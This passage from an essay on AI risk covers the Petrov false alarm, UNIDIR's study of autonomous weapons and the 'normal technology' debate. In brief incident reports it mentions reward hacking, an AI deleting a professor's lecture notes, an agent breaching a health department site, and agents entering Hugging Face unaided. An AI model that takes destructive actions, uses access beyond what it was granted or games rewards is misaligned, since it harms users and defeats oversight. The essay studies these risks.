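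He had several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Its designers had not programmed it to allow for that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his commanders would still have had to decide what to do, and they too might have waited for radar confirmation. Because he stopped the process early, nobody knows whether it would have led to a launch. The incident became public only in the 1990s, so until then no open record of near misses included it.

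UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, takes a darker view of such episodes in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The study argues that the world has come very close to nuclear war more than once and that only the intuition and initiative of individuals prevented it. It is about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It raises the possibility that two sides' weapons might react to each other faster than anyone could follow, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash.

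A program in Petrov's place would not necessarily have raised the alarm. A simple rule, such as waiting for radar to confirm a launch, would have given the right answer that night, and panic would not have kept a program from applying it. But somebody would have had to write the rule beforehand. Petrov compared the alarm with his general idea of how a war would start, so he did not need to have foreseen that sunlight on clouds could set it off. Designers who remove the officer lose protection against false alarms they did not foresee, unless they replace his judgment with something equally general.

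Keeping a person in the loop may not be enough either. UNIDIR describes how people come to rely on automated advice and stop looking for evidence against it. The danger grows when a machine acts without being told to, its operator does not fully understand it, and it gives her little information about what it will do next. Petrov was better placed because he had a second source of information and good reason to doubt a new system, but an officer whose satellite system had been accurate for twenty years might have believed its warning.

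Military aims also compete with safety. A commander may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and may want the weapon to behave unpredictably so that the enemy cannot counter it. UNIDIR concludes that governments have to decide what kinds of weapon are acceptable, because neither good design nor human supervision can remove the risk. It suggests a ban or moratorium, or common technical standards, but doubts that either will happen soon.

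### The case that AI is a normal technology

The strongest reason to expect no catastrophe is that people have learned to live with dangerous technologies before. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades.

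Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difference between inventing a method and using it widely. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products, and users have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators, insurers and customers there demand evidence.

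When a technology spreads slowly, people have time to notice accidents and correct them. On this view, a machine that follows instructions too literally will cause minor damage, such as broken vases, and its owners will repair it or get rid of it long before anyone puts it in charge of a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that carelessness often hurts a firm's business. Uber and Cruise gave up their own driverless taxis after serious accidents, while Waymo expanded. They add that people can control a very capable system with ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, even if its objectives are imperfect.

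Much of the record fits this account. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares after the Flash Crash, and Thaman's simple protections removed most reward hacking without changing the models. Many accidents are also local and reversible. In November 2026, the OECD monitor listed an incident in which Claude deleted a Chicago law professor's lecture notes for the year during a routine edit, though he got the files back. Governments also react. The same list includes Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator, announced about five months after an OpenAI agent breached a health department's website.

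Aviation is the best precedent. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Airlines achieved this partly because American law requires them to report accidents and investigators examine the causes, not just because they flew more. The precedent therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism only if AI companies are similarly open.

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still worry about speed, scale and irreversibility.

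Speed matters because correction takes time. A factory owner had to rebuild around electric motors, but an agent needs only a password to start work. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by themselves, without first earning trust there through years of good behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people extend a machine's powers step by step. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions may improve and still fall behind if the systems they oversee improve faster.

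A single software fault can cause widespread harm because many users run the same code. A bad update can affect every company that installs it, whereas a bad driver crashes one car. The developer can send a repair to everyone just as quickly, but it comes in time only if somebody notices the fault before it does its damage.

Irreversibility is the most serious of the three objections, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Airlines became safe after many crashes, and the rest of the world could investigate each one. If the first failure of some future system were permanent, a long history of correcting smaller failures would not help. But this objection also has the least evidence behind it, for the reasons that Sienicki and Sienicki give.

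The two sides expect different things, so observations could move the argument:

| What to measure | Favours the normal-technology view | Favours its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per job as use grows | They fall steadily | They stay level or rise |
| Organisations affected by one fault | Usually one | Often many, within hours |
| Time to notice and stop a fault | Shorter than the time it takes to spread | Longer, and getting longer |
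| Faults that somebody has already corrected | They rarely return elsewhere | They keep returning in new forms |
| Recovery | Quick and nearly complete | Slower, with more permanent losses |

Another year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for either side, because both expect most years to pass without one. The calculation for 100 companies also shows how long a shared weakness can stay hidden.

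Most of these measurements need data that only developers and their customers have. Recovery is an exception, because an organisation can test it without waiting for an accident. A hospital that relies on agents could switch them off for a day, work manually, and time how long it takes to restore its records from a backup the agents cannot reach.
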